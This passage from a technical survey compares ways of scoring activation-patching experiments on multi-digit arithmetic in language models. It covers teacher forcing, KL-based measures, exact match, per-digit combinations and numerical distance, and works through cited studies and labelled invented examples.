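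A patch can also improve the teacher-forced score without producing the intended number. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a patch between two versions of a model made the intended digit more likely than the original digit in 42.2% of cases, but it never produced the complete intended answer.

Despite these results, teacher forcing can still be appropriate for locating components. Editing methods have to work in ordinary use, so evaluations of them must measure the total effect, but a patching experiment may need to keep a change in the first digit from affecting later ones. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses teacher forcing for a related reason, to study how changes propagate along a fixed answer without the randomness of sampled text.

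#### Effects that free generation exaggerates

When the model generates the earlier digits itself, a component can appear to compute digits that it does not. If a component at "=" carries only the hundreds digit of the source answer, patching it can still change the tens digit, because the generated hundreds digit is part of the input when the model predicts the tens digit.

Always choosing the most likely digit removes the randomness of sampling, but it introduces a threshold. A patch that raises the probability of 6 from 1% to 45% may leave the generated digit at 5, while a slightly stronger patch changes it to 6. All the effects that depend on having a 6 in the context then appear at once.

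For a pair such as 578 and 562, the two settings give the same result for the tens digit as long as the patched model still starts with 5. The patch then leaves the first digit unchanged, so it cannot affect the tens digit through the earlier text. Such pairs isolate the patch's direct effect on the tens digit better than the main pair does.

The choice also matters little when the first digit determines the rest of the answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers with different first digits. Its patches had very similar success rates whether the researchers scored the next token or the whole generated number. Once the model has written the first digit, only one of the two numbers fits, and the model can copy the second digit from the prompt. An addition prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model can't copy the later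 digits from it.

### Sun's two measures for several tokens

Sun, whose study of addition in Gemma 2 2B appeared earlier, defines one measure that fixes the earlier tokens and another that averages over them. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ departs from another, $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

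It is zero when the distributions are identical. Let $P$ be the model's predictions without the patch and $Q$ its predictions with it, both given the prompt. If the correct answer has two tokens and starts with $t_1^*$, Sun's next-token measure is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(t_1) \,\|\, Q(t_1)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(t_2 \mid t_1^*) \,\|\, Q(t_2 \mid t_1^*)\big)$$

and the joint-token measure is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(t_1) \,\|\, Q(t_1)\big) + \sum_{t_1} P(t_1)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(t_2 \mid t_1) \,\|\, Q(t_2 \mid t_1)\big)$$

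Despite its name, the next-token measure covers every token of the answer, using teacher forcing with the correct digits. The joint measure includes every first token the model might have generated and weights each by its probability without the patch.

Suppose the unpatched model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct first digit, 5, and 0.4 to 6. A patch leaves the predictions after a 5 unchanged but produces a divergence of 2 after a 6. The second term is then 0 in the next-token measure and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in the joint measure.

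The joint measure takes a lot of computation because the number of possible prefixes grows with each digit. Counting only digits, the second term covers 10 prefixes, the third covers 100, and the ninth covers 100 million. Sun notes that the joint measure requires approximations, while the next-token measure can be computed exactly. An experimenter could sample prefixes from the unpatched model, but this would add some noise. If the model gives each correct digit a probability near 1, one prefix has almost all the weight and the two measures nearly agree. They can differ most on sums that are hard for the model.

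The joint measure compares the full distributions over answers, but it does not count the influence of generated digits on later ones as an extra effect. If a patch changes only the first digit and the model then continues as it normally would after that digit, the second term is zero. Neither measure records the direction of a change, so a patch that turns 579 into 685 and one that turns it into nonsense can both score highly.

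#### The results for Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 connections between components. Patching each one separately for all 64 combinations of operand length would have been slow, so Sun used gradients to estimate the effects on the next-token measure, a method called attribution patching. Each prompt included three worked examples.

Sun then compared the 64 sets of scores by rank correlation. Grouping those with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave the roughly five families described earlier. The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 combinations form a single group, and between 0.58 and 0.79 most of the possible families appear. A two-dimensional map of the scores that used no threshold also separated the five families.

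Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Sun tested 1,000 sums for each combination and counted an answer as correct only if it matched completely. Accuracy fell sharply between some neighbouring combinations in different families, such as 6+6 and 6+7 digits, but declined smoothly within a family. Exponential curves fitted two of the families with an $R^2$ above 0.99, though each curve had three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eight points.

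Because the measure covers every digit, different ways of finding the first digit can explain the families only in part.

#### Could longer answers make the circuits look different?

The following argument is analysis, and Sun did not test it. Like the average token probability in the previous section, the next-token measure can rank components differently as answers get longer, because it adds a term for every token. Suppose connection A contributes 3 to the first digit and nothing to the others, while connection B contributes 1 to each later digit. In a two-digit answer, A scores 3 and B scores 1. In a nine-digit answer, A still scores 3 but B scores 8. The ranking reverses even though the model uses each connection the same way in both answers.

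Dividing by the number of tokens would not help, because it scales all the scores for a given answer length equally and leaves their ranks unchanged. Sun uses rank correlation, which already removes differences in overall scale. Some connections would still gain more than others from the extra digits.

But answer length alone can't explain the families. Sums of two seven-digit numbers and sums of two eight-digit numbers fall in the same family, as do shorter sums of equal-length operands. 8+2-digit and 2+8-digit sums have equally long answers but fall in different families.

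The mix of operations is a better explanation along these lines. When the model adds a two-digit number to an eight-digit number, it has to add the last two digits and can mostly copy the other six. When both operands have eight digits, it has to add at every position. Summing effects over the answer's digits would then give mostly a copying circuit in the first case and an adding circuit in the second, even if the model handled each digit by a fixed method. Scoring each answer digit separately would test this. If the circuit for the units digit is the same for 8+2 and 8+8 digits, the difference between their families comes from the mix of copied and added digits.

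The mix of operations would still not explain why swapping the operands' lengths changes the model's accuracy.

### Where the patch has to act

Scoring all the digits does not help if the patch misses the place where the model computes them. A digit-level model may compute the tens digit one position after "=", where it can still use the base prompt's operands.

For example, patching the layer-20 MLP at "=" might change the 5 of 579 to a 6 and leave the 7 unchanged. Layer 20 could still help compute the tens digit, because the same MLP runs again one position later. The interventions in *Modular Arithmetic* all act at the last token of the prompt, so for Gemma 2 9B they can test only what the model does as it prepares the first digit.

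#### Patching once or at every step

An experimenter can patch the activation at "=" once and let the model generate the answer, or also patch each answer position as the model reaches it. The single patch tests what the activation at "=" contributes. Patching every position tests a component's contribution to the whole number, but it can't show which position mattered for a given digit.

The software can accidentally change one experiment into the other. Most programs cache the keys and values from earlier positions, so a patch at "=" still affects the rest of the answer as the model generates it. If the program recomputes the whole sequence at every step, the patch disappears after the first digit unless the experimenter reapplies it each time.

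The opposite mistake is to patch "the last position" at every step. This also inserts the stored activation from "=" at the first digit's position, where it may push the model to write another 6. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* warns that repeated interventions can amplify one another and proposes changing the cache once instead.

#### Positions that hold different digits

Patching the answer positions creates a further problem. In the main pair, the base run has a 5 after the "=" sign and the source run has a 6. An activation copied from that position may carry the tens digit the source run computed, but it may also carry the information that the token there is a 6. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream before the first layer has the same effect as replacing the 5 with a 6. The patch then lets the source run's first digit influence the next digit through the text,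 which teacher forcing was meant to prevent.

There are three ways to set up the runs for a patch at the first digit's position:

| Digits supplied | Base run | Source run | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run's own digit | 123+456=5 | 123+562=6 | The patch can carry the 6 itself |
| The source digit in both | 123+456=6 | 123+562=6 | The base run contains a false digit |
| A digit both answers share | 347+231=5 | 347+215=5 | Excludes pairs such as the main one |

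Supplying the shared digit tests the tens digit most clearly, because both runs are correct and the position holds the same token. If both runs are given the source digit, the model has to continue an answer it would almost never have started. It may then generate digits that keep the number close to the true sum, as in the 391 example, which is a different task from ordinary addition.

Free generation has the same problem. The source activations come from positions that hold 6 and 8, so if the patched model writes 6 and then 7, its digits match the source at the first position but not the second. This mismatch is less predictable because it varies from prompt to prompt.

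### Patching all the answer positions in Qwen 2.5

In 2026, Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, patched several positions at once in Qwen 2.5 7B, which writes one digit per token. He used multiplication prompts such as "For example, 7x24=168". For each layer, he recorded the residual stream at "=", "1" and "6", where the model predicts "1", "6" and "8" respectively.

Batson compared three kinds of patch:

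- **Average for one digit:** the average residual stream over all problems with a given digit in a given place, such as a 6 in the tens.
- **Average for one answer:** the average over all problems with exactly the same answer, with a separate vector for each position.
- **Swap from one prompt:** the residual stream from a single problem with the desired answer.

The patches succeeded at nearly the same depth. At layer 20, the model was very unlikely to write the patched-in answer. This probability rose over layers 22 to 24, depending on the operand, the digit and the kind of patch. All three patches had reached their full effect by layer 24.

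Success in the last few layers is unsurprising because overwriting the whole residual stream at the end of the network replaces the prediction itself. The informative result is that the takeover happens several layers earlier in this 28-layer model, but not before layer 22.

Swapping in activations from a single prompt, such as 7×24, might succeed because they carry the operands, which later layers then multiply. Averaging activations over 7×24, 8×21 and 12×14 helps rule this out, because it keeps the shared answer, 168, and blurs the operands. This control is weaker for an answer such as 161, whose only factorisation into numbers below 100 is 7×23, in either order.

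The probability at layer 20 may be low because the model has not yet computed the answer, or because later attention heads still fetch the base operands from the prompt and override the patch. In either case, the activations at those positions are not yet enough to determine the output.

Batson was replying to another researcher who had edited activations at layer 20 to represent a different digit. The model wrote the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. If layer 20 is too early for even a complete swap to work, that low success rate is weak evidence that the edits were poor.

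The same discussion included two other ways of tracking the answer through the layers. One, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding matrix to an intermediate residual stream to see which token scores highest. By layer 24, Batson's patches already had their full effect, but the logit lens had barely begun to give the correct digits higher scores. The model can evidently use the information before it is in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode.

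Linear probes, which the other researcher trained at each layer to predict the output digit, gave an earlier signal. At layer 20, the probe's top prediction was correct 50.8% of the time, and its top three included the correct digit 90% of the time. Batson observed that a probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20 and doubted that the model had done the multiplication so early. He suspected that attention had only brought over information from which a probe could partly infer the answer.

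## Exact match, and scoring each digit separately

The simplest score is whether the patched model produces the intended number when it generates its answer freely. This requires no choice of prefix or list of rival answers, but it discards most of the information about how the patch changed the model's predictions. Scoring each digit separately recovers part of that information.

### From likelihood to exact match

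Let $\hat{y}$ be the number that the patched model writes and $a$ the target. Exact match is

$$\mathrm{EM}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The flip rate is the average of this score over many pairs of prompts. The target is often the source answer, 685 in the main pair, but it can be any number that a hypothesis predicts, such as 679 for a patch that should transfer only the hundreds digit.

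How exact match relates to the whole-answer log-likelihood $S$ depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it samples from its predicted probabilities, the chance of an exact match is $e^S$, as noted earlier:

$$P(\hat{y} = a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) = e^{S(a)}$$

If $S$ includes the probability that the number ends after $a$, exact match averaged over many samples measures the same quantity as $S$, expressed as a probability. In the invented patched run used earlier, 685 has a probability of 3.6%, so about 36 samples in 1,000 would match.

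Most experimenters use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token. Exact match then applies a threshold at every step:

$$\mathrm{EM}_{\text{greedy}}(a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[a_t = \arg\max_v \, p(v \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\right]$$

The same patched run scores 0 for 685 if 7 is still the most likely digit after the 6.

If $e^{S(a)}$ is above one half, every factor in the product is too, so greedy decoding must write $a$. Below one half, greedy decoding may or may not write $a$. If each of a number's three digits is the most likely token at its position, with a probability of 0.4, the number scores 1, although sampling would produce it only 6.4% of the time. Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely number. Suppose the first digit is 5 with a probability of 55% and 6 with a probability of 45%, but the probability is spread much more evenly over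 the continuations after the 5 than after the 6. Then 579 might have a probability of 28% and 685 one of 43%, and greedy decoding would still write 579.

### What the thresholds hide

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete score can make real contributors look unimportant, or attribute the whole effect to a single component because it happened to push the output past the threshold. Suppose 579 leads 685 by 10 logits in Llama 3, and patching each of three components shifts the difference by 4 logits towards 685. Patching any one or two of them leaves the output at 579, and patching all three changes it to 685. With exact match, an experimenter would find no effect when patching them one at a time, and would attribute the whole effect to the last one when patching them cumulatively. Measuring the logit difference would show an effect of 4 logits for each component.

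A component that fully controls one digit also scores zero. If three components each carry one digit of 685, patching them one at a time changes 579 to 679, 589 and 575. None of these matches 685, even though the three components together determine the whole answer.

Exact match can also make a gradual change look sudden, because it requires every digit to be right. If each of three digits is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole number is right with probability $q^3$. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of skills that seem to appear abruptly as models grow, cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Under the independence assumption, these correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right, a much steadier climb. The survey also lists tasks, such as French-to-English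 translation, where performance still jumps under scores that give partial credit, so exact match does not explain every jump. Similarly, a sharp rise in a plot of flip rate against layer could reflect either a sudden change in the model's digit predictions or a gradual one that exact match makes look sudden.

The mix of problems matters for a similar reason. Bie and colleagues found that leading commercial models often make mistakes on "close carries", columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These errors largely fit a model in which each close carry fails independently with probability $p$, so a sum with $n$ of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. A patch that raised $p$ from 2% to 10% would lower accuracy by 8 percentage points on sums with one close carry and by 31 on sums with five.

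Exact match saturates once an intervention gets every answer right. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares patches along directions found by optimisation with patches of a component's whole state. In 1,103 cases, the learned direction moved the log odds beyond the benchmark set by the whole-state patch, but its accuracy was significantly higher in only 555 of them. In another 317, both interventions got every test pair right, so accuracy could not distinguish them.

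Finally, exact match counts a formatting failure as a failed transfer. A patch may carry over 685 but also make the model begin with a word, and a scoring program that expects a digit will reject the answer. The model can also add extra digits at the end. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, some patches that should have made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 11 produced 111, and others produced 102 or 105 instead of 10. Reporting the share of outputs that the program could read as numbers separates some formatting failures from arithmetic failures. It misses cases like 111, which is a readable number, so finding those requires reading the outputs.

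### The case for exact match

Exact match scores the output the model generates. Under greedy decoding, this compares the target with every other possible output, whereas the answer margin compares it with only one.

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the first-token and whole-number scores mentioned earlier agree closely for patches along a few selected directions, but not when the researchers copy the whole residual stream. In one pair, the model had to compare 55 and 33 in the base prompt and 55 and 70 in the source prompt. Copying the state at the second number's last digit, after layer 13, should make the model treat the second number as the larger and answer 33. It answered 30. The 3 comes from the base prompt, and the 0 apparently comes from the source's 70, whose last digit sat at the patched position. Over 400 such pairs, the first digit matched the intended answer in 98.0%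 of cases, but the whole number matched in only 11.5%.

Exact match also means the same thing for every tokenizer, because it depends on the text and not on how the model splits it. A flip rate of 50% can be compared between Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but a difference of 5 logits between two whole numbers has no direct counterpart in a model that writes numbers one digit at a time.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploration and consider discrete ones a good fit for confirmation. When searching for components, researchers need to detect small contributions. Once they have a proposed circuit, they can use accuracy to test directly whether it gets the answer right.

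### A sharp boundary in Llama 3

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, a study from February 2026, uses a strict version of exact match. It gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "Calculate: 123+456 = ", with sums from 200 to 999, and read one token as the answer. For pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, it copied the residual stream after one layer from the source prompt into the base prompt, either at the last token alone or at all the other tokens. "Strict transfer" is the share of pairs for which the model then output the source prompt's sum. The study counted non-numeric outputs as failures.

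| Layer of the patch | Strict transfer, last token patched | Strict transfer, all other tokens patched |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.00 | about 0.99 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | about 0.00 |

Up to layer 16, the earlier tokens determine the answer. From layer 17, the last token does.

As a second test, the study set the output of attention to zero in every layer from a chosen layer onward. If the last token already holds all the information the model needs, the model should still answer correctly. According to the text, removing attention from layer 17 onward is harmless, but in the table, accuracy is about 0% when attention is removed in layers 17–32 and at least 99.9% when it is removed in layers 18–32.

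The patching result supports the table. If the last token's state is insufficient after layer 16 but sufficient after layer 17, attention in layer 17 must still be bringing in information from other tokens, because no other component can. The discrepancy may come from inconsistent layer numbering, since the final layer is 32 in the main text and 31 in the appendix.

#### How much of the sharpness comes from the score

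For a single pair, greedy decoding produces a jump from 0 to 1 even if the source answer's lead over the alternatives grows slowly. Across many pairs, the flip rate should rise more gradually, because different pairs flip at different layers. Suppose the source answer's lead over the strongest alternative rises by 1 logit per layer on average, and the pairs' leads are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The flip rate would then take about nine layers to rise from 1% to 99%. For it to rise that much in one layer, the average lead would have to increase by more than 4.6 standard deviations.

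So the threshold could not have turned a slow, uneven change into this boundary. Either the lead rose steeply at layer 17 or the pairs all crossed at nearly the same point. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the same model needs only two layers of information transfer to the last token, which supports a steep rise.

Strict transfer doesn't measure partial transfer, so the last token could have received a good deal of information by layer 16 and still score 0.00. *Modular Arithmetic* gives a reason to suspect this. It patched single attention layers in Llama 3 8B and found that information about the second operand reached the last token at layer 15, and information about the first at layer 16. A last-token patch between those two points would carry over only the source's second operand. With 123+456 as the base and 347+231 as the source, the model would compute 123+231=354, and strict transfer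 would count this as a failure even though one of the two operands had transferred.

On this account, patching all the other tokens at that depth should also produce a mixed sum, 347+456=803, but the February 2026 study summarises strict transfer for those patches as about 0.99 all the way to layer 16. Checking the outputs for 354 and 803 would settle whether the operands arrive separately. The attention test cannot settle this, because it changes the intervention but keeps the same all-or-nothing score.

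### Eight combinations of digits

*Modular Arithmetic*, from August 2025, replaces the single target with eight, because each digit of a three-digit output can match either the base answer (b) or the source answer (s). For the main pair, the combinations are 579 (bbb), 575 (bbs), 589 (bsb), 679 (sbb), 585 (bss), 675 (sbs), 689 (ssb) and 685 (sss). In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, each of these numbers is a single token, so one prediction contains all eight probabilities.

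The researchers used the scores to test whether separate groups of MLP neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. For each digit position, they copied only the activations of neurons with high Fisher scores from source to base at the last token, and measured the change in each combination. In Llama 3 8B, the patch ran from layer 15 or 16 to layer 24, and the three groups together made up about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer. If the units group controls only the units, patching it should raise 575 and none of the other source combinations.

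The table gives results for addition over 200 pairs of prompts with different second operands and no carries. The last column, calculated by adding up the published changes, is the part of the base answer's lost probability that went to outputs outside the eight.

| Model | Digit patched | Rise of intended combination (points) | Flip rate | Lost to other outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Units | 30.9 | 51% | 30 |
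| Llama 3 8B | Tens | 22.8 | 33% | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hundreds | 45.6 | 68.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | Units | 23.2 | 24% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Tens | 17.7 | 15% | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Hundreds | 29.7 | 33.5% | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Units | 27.8 | 44% | 35 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Tens | 42.6 | 54% | 29 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Hundreds | 37.4 | 51.5% | 34 |

In every row, the intended combination gained more than any of the other seven, which is good evidence that the groups are at least partly specialised. Exact match against the full source answer would not have shown this, because the units patch in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of that answer by only 2.8 points.

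The separation is incomplete. The same patch raised the four combinations containing the source's units digit by a total of 46.9 points, but a third of that gain went to combinations that also contained another source digit, usually the tens. The researchers also report each group at the selection threshold that worked best, so these results are best cases.

The last column is harder to interpret. An output outside the eight has at least one digit from neither prompt, or isn't a three-digit number at all. If a units patch turns 579 into 576, it has failed to transfer the source's 5 but has changed only the units digit, which would support specialisation. If it turns 579 into 412, it has damaged the model. Adding up the probabilities of all the three-digit tokens with a given digit in a given place would distinguish these cases without extra model runs.

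#### Probability and flip rate compared

The study reports both measures for three models, two operations and two choices of which operand differs, which makes 12 cases. The two measures rank the three digit positions in the same order in 11 of them. The exception is addition in OLMo 2 when the first operand differs, where the hundreds patch has a larger effect than the units patch by probability (35.8 against 30.8 points) but a smaller one by flip rate (45% against 50.5%). With 200 pairs, each flip rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

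The flip rate and the rise in probability agree less well in size. The flip rate is larger in all 24 results for Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2, but smaller in 10 of the 12 for Llama 3 70B. A threshold would produce this pattern, because a pair counts as a full flip when a patch lifts the intended answer to a probability of 60%, but adds nothing to the flip rate when the patch lifts it to 20% and the base answer stays ahead. The patches were weaker in the 70B model, so more of its pairs probably fell short of the threshold. Its base answer never lost more than 41 points on average, compared with at least 50 in the other two models.

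The size of the difference between the models therefore depends on the measure. For the tens digit in subtraction, with the second operand varied, the effect in Llama 3 8B is 1.3 times that in the 70B model by probability and 2.6 times by flip rate.

#### When each digit is its own token

In Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, no single prediction covers all eight combinations, and *Modular Arithmetic* scores Gemma 2 on the first digit alone. The whole-answer log-likelihood $S$, as used in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, allows the full comparison. The experimenter computes $S$ for each of the eight numbers with the patch applied, then takes $e^S$ to get its probability. Four patched runs are enough, one for each pair of leading digits (57, 58, 67 and 68), because each run gives the predictions for the last digit and the two before it.

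The table below completes the invented patched run with some further made-up values.

| Answer | Combination | Hundreds × tens × units | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 679 | sbb | 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 | 56.7% |
| 689 | ssb | 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.60 | 10.8% |
| 579 | bbb | 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 6.8% |
| 685 | sss | 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.20 | 3.6% |
| 675 | sbs | 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.05 | 3.2% |
| 589 | bsb | 0.08 × 0.04 × 0.70 | 0.2% |
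| 575 | bbs | 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 585 | bss | 0.08 × 0.04 × 0.10 | 0.03% |

Unlike the answer margin, these probabilities show that the patched model would usually write 679 and that 18.5% of the probability went to outputs outside the set.

Each product is the probability that the model would write the number when sampling freely, so it includes the effect of earlier digits on later ones. A high value for 689 could therefore come partly from the model having already written the 6. This cannot happen in Llama 3, which writes the whole number in one step.

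### Two targets for the same edit

Replacing one digit of the answer gives the same result as redoing the sum with one input digit changed, unless a carry is involved. In that case, the experimenter has to decide which result counts as success.

*Modular Arithmetic* tested this in Llama 3 8B. The base prompt was 347+231=578, and the source prompt was 347+415=762, where the units produce a carry (7+5=12). If the units neurons hold only the last digit of the answer, patching them should change the 8 to a 2 and give 572. If they also carry the 1 into the tens, the model should write 582, the answer to 347+235. The test used 200 pairs like this and 200 with a carry from the tens to the hundreds, where the two targets were 528 and 628. In both cases, the swapped digit gained the most probability, and the carry-adjusted answer gained much less.

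The researchers conclude that the digit groups work largely independently and that the model handles carries elsewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes the same result as a failure to adjust the carry, and questions whether such circuits are faithful to how models add. Both descriptions fit the data. The patch would count as a success if scored by the flip rate for 572 and as a failure if scored by the flip rate for 582, so choosing to report only one rate would determine the conclusion in advance.

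The right target depends on where the edit acts. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, edited an operand. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed the number's representation in layer 3 so that one digit moved by 5, for example from 375 to 325. Because they added zero, the sum computed from the edited operand is the same as the original answer with that digit moved by 5. With "375 + 150 =", the two targets would differ. The edited operand would give 325 + 150 = 475, while moving the tens digit of the original answer, 525, by 5 would give 575. Only 475 would be evidence that the model added the edited number.

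*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* edits the last token's residual stream after the boundary. For each value of a digit, it computes a direction by subtracting the average activation for other values from the average for that one. It then removes the old digit's direction and adds the new one's. If the sum is $s$ and the edit changes $v$ to $v'$ in the place worth $10^k$, the target is

$$s' = s + (v' - v) \cdot 10^k$$

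Although the study presents this target as allowing for carries, the formula just replaces the digit when $v$ is the sum's actual digit in that place: changing the tens digit of 423 from 2 to 5 gives 453, and changing the units digit of 578 from 8 to 2 gives 572. A carry can arise only if $v$ stands for something else, such as the total of the operands' units digits, which runs from 0 to 18. Raising that total from 8 to 12 would turn 578 into 582. For edits to the digits of the result, the strict score therefore has the same target as the digit swap in *Modular Arithmetic*.

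These edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same neighbouring digit. For example, directions for the tens digit learned from sums in the 400s mostly failed on sums in another hundred until they were rotated with a map fitted between the two contexts. Random rotations did not help. The strict score probably overstates how badly the unrotated directions failed. In a related comparison, directions for the units total at layer 24 had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 across contexts, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. A direction from another context with that much overlap would still push partly the right way, but perhaps not far enough to change the output.

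Checking the other digits separately helps to interpret a failed edit only if change in the target digit is also measured. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* chose pairs in which reversing an incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, so the two kinds of target coincide. Its activation patches never produced the full intended answer. They left all the other digits intact in 92.2% of cases, but a patch that did nothing would have done so every time. An intervention that learned which part of the activation to swap changed the target digit in 14.1% of cases in the final version of the model, preserved the others in 90.3% and produced the exact answer in 12.5%.

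Scoring a digit on its own can also miss a change in the carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small multiplication model, patches activations that may hold the carry into a column. If the patch lowers the carry by $\Delta$, the column's digit should change from $d$ to $(d - \Delta) \bmod 10$. Carries in multiplication can exceed 9, and a change of exactly 10 leaves the digit the same. The study notes that a successful patch then looks the same as one that had no effect.

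Separate targets can also test what information a patch transferred when the question isn't about carrying digits. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* used two-step problems, in which a model needs an intermediate value to reach the answer. It replaced the states between the intermediate step and the answer with those from a partner problem. If those states held only the intermediate value, the model should combine it with the base problem's other number. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. The partner's final answer appeared in 8% of the pairs where the two answers differed. Measuring only how often the answer changed would have combined these outcomes.

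### Numerical distance as a graded score

Another way to give partial credit is to measure how far the output is from the source answer. With $b$ as the base answer and $r$ as the source answer, a graded score could be

$$G = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - r|}{|b - r|}$$

which is 0 for the base answer and 1 for the source answer. For the main pair, the distance between them is 106.

| Output | Digits transferred | Distance from 685 | $G$ |
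|---|---|---|---|
| 575 | Units | 110 | −0.04 |
| 589 | Tens | 96 | 0.09 |
| 679 | Hundreds | 6 | 0.94 |
| 585 | Tens and units | 100 | 0.06 |
| 685 | All | 0 | 1 |

Numerical distance has much the same weakness as a first-token measure. Under it, a patch that transfers the units digit perfectly gets a negative score, and a patch that transfers two digits scores far below one that transfers only the first digit.

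It would still be a sensible score if models represented a sum as a noisy quantity, because a small disturbance would then produce a nearby number, but the evidence on errors mostly suggests that they don't. Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B and found that most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. When the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834.

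Even for a single digit, numerical closeness to the correct value may mean little. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, when linear probes misread a digit copied from the question, their readings were no closer to the true digit than random guesses. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when small Qwen models get a low-order digit of a product wrong, they tend to preserve its parity, so the digit is off by an even number. An error of 2 in the units digit may therefore leave more of the computation intact than an error of 1.

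The same work supports a partial exception for the highest digits of a product, where errors are more often off by one. *The Shape of Addition* makes a broader case for magnitude, arguing that many addition errors in models with digit-level tokenisation occur when the model rounds a correct continuous quantity to the wrong digit. Its evidence comes from probes and visualisations of activations, which do not establish how the model computes the answer. But the account fits mistakes near a carry, such as 391 for 401, where the answer is numerically close but two digits are wrong.

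Counting wrong digits has the opposite weakness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects to edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, because writing 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one error despite being 7,000 off. That objection is fair when measuring arithmetic skill, but a count of one error is more informative when locating a component that controls the thousands digit. Digit counts can also mislead when carries are involved, since 599 and 600 differ by 1 but share no digits.

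A tolerance based on distance can complicate comparisons between digits, as it does in Levy and Geva's editing experiment. The exact intended number appeared in 15% of edits to the hundreds, 10% to the tens and 15% to the units. Levy and Geva also counted results as "close" if they were within roughly one step of the intended number, where a step is 100 for the hundreds and 1 for the units. This raised the figures to 47%, 50% and 50%. For a target in the middle of the range, about a fifth of all numbers below 1,000 would count as close after an edit to the hundreds, but only three would after an edit to the units. The 50% for the units is therefore much stronger evidence that the edits worked than the 47% for the hundreds.

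Numerical distance is most useful when the hypothesis is about the size of the answer. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for results between 150 and 180. Patching it might move the answer into that range without determining its exact value, and exact match and digit counts would both understate this effect.

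## Whether the measures credit the same components

Two measures can rank the same components differently even when both are computed correctly. The invented example below shows how this happens in a model that writes one digit per token. The base answer is again 579 and the source answer is 685. Each cell gives two probabilities, first for the source digit and then for the base digit, each given the earlier digits of its own answer.

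| Run | 6 against 5 | 8 after 6, 7 after 5 | 5 after 68, 9 after 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 0.02, 0.96 | 0.05, 0.98 | 0.04, 0.99 |
| Patch A | 0.90, 0.08 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Patch B | unchanged | 0.90, 0.08 | unchanged |
| Patch C | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |

The first-token logit difference is ln(0.02/0.96) = −3.87 without a patch. Patch A raises it by 6.29, to ln(0.90/0.08) = +2.42. The same calculation for each digit gives the other entries below, and the rise in the answer margin is the sum of the rises for the three digits.

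| Patch | Hundreds (first token) | Tens | Units | Answer margin | Exact match with 685 | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6.29 | 0 | 0 | +6.29 | 0 | 6, then a digit other than 8 |
| B | 0 | +5.40 | 0 | +5.40 | 0 | 5, then a digit other than 7 |
| C | +3.10 | +2.57 | +2.80 | +8.47 | 0 | 579 |

The first-token measure ranks the components A, C, B, the margin ranks them C, A, B, and exact match scores all three zero. A and C swap order because A leads by 3.19 on the hundreds digit and C leads by 5.37 on the other two digits. In general, the two continuous measures rank a pair of components differently only when one component's lead on the later digits is larger than the other's lead on the first.

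Patch C has the largest effect on the margin, but it is the only one of the three that leaves the output at 579. It shifts every digit toward its value in 685, but not enough to change any of them. If the model sampled its digits instead of always taking the most likely one, it would write 685 in 4.8% of runs under patch C, 0.18% under A and 0.07% under B, the same order as by margin. The patches therefore tie under exact match because of greedy decoding. Counting any change from 579 as a success would rank A and B above C.

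### Comparisons on single-token answers

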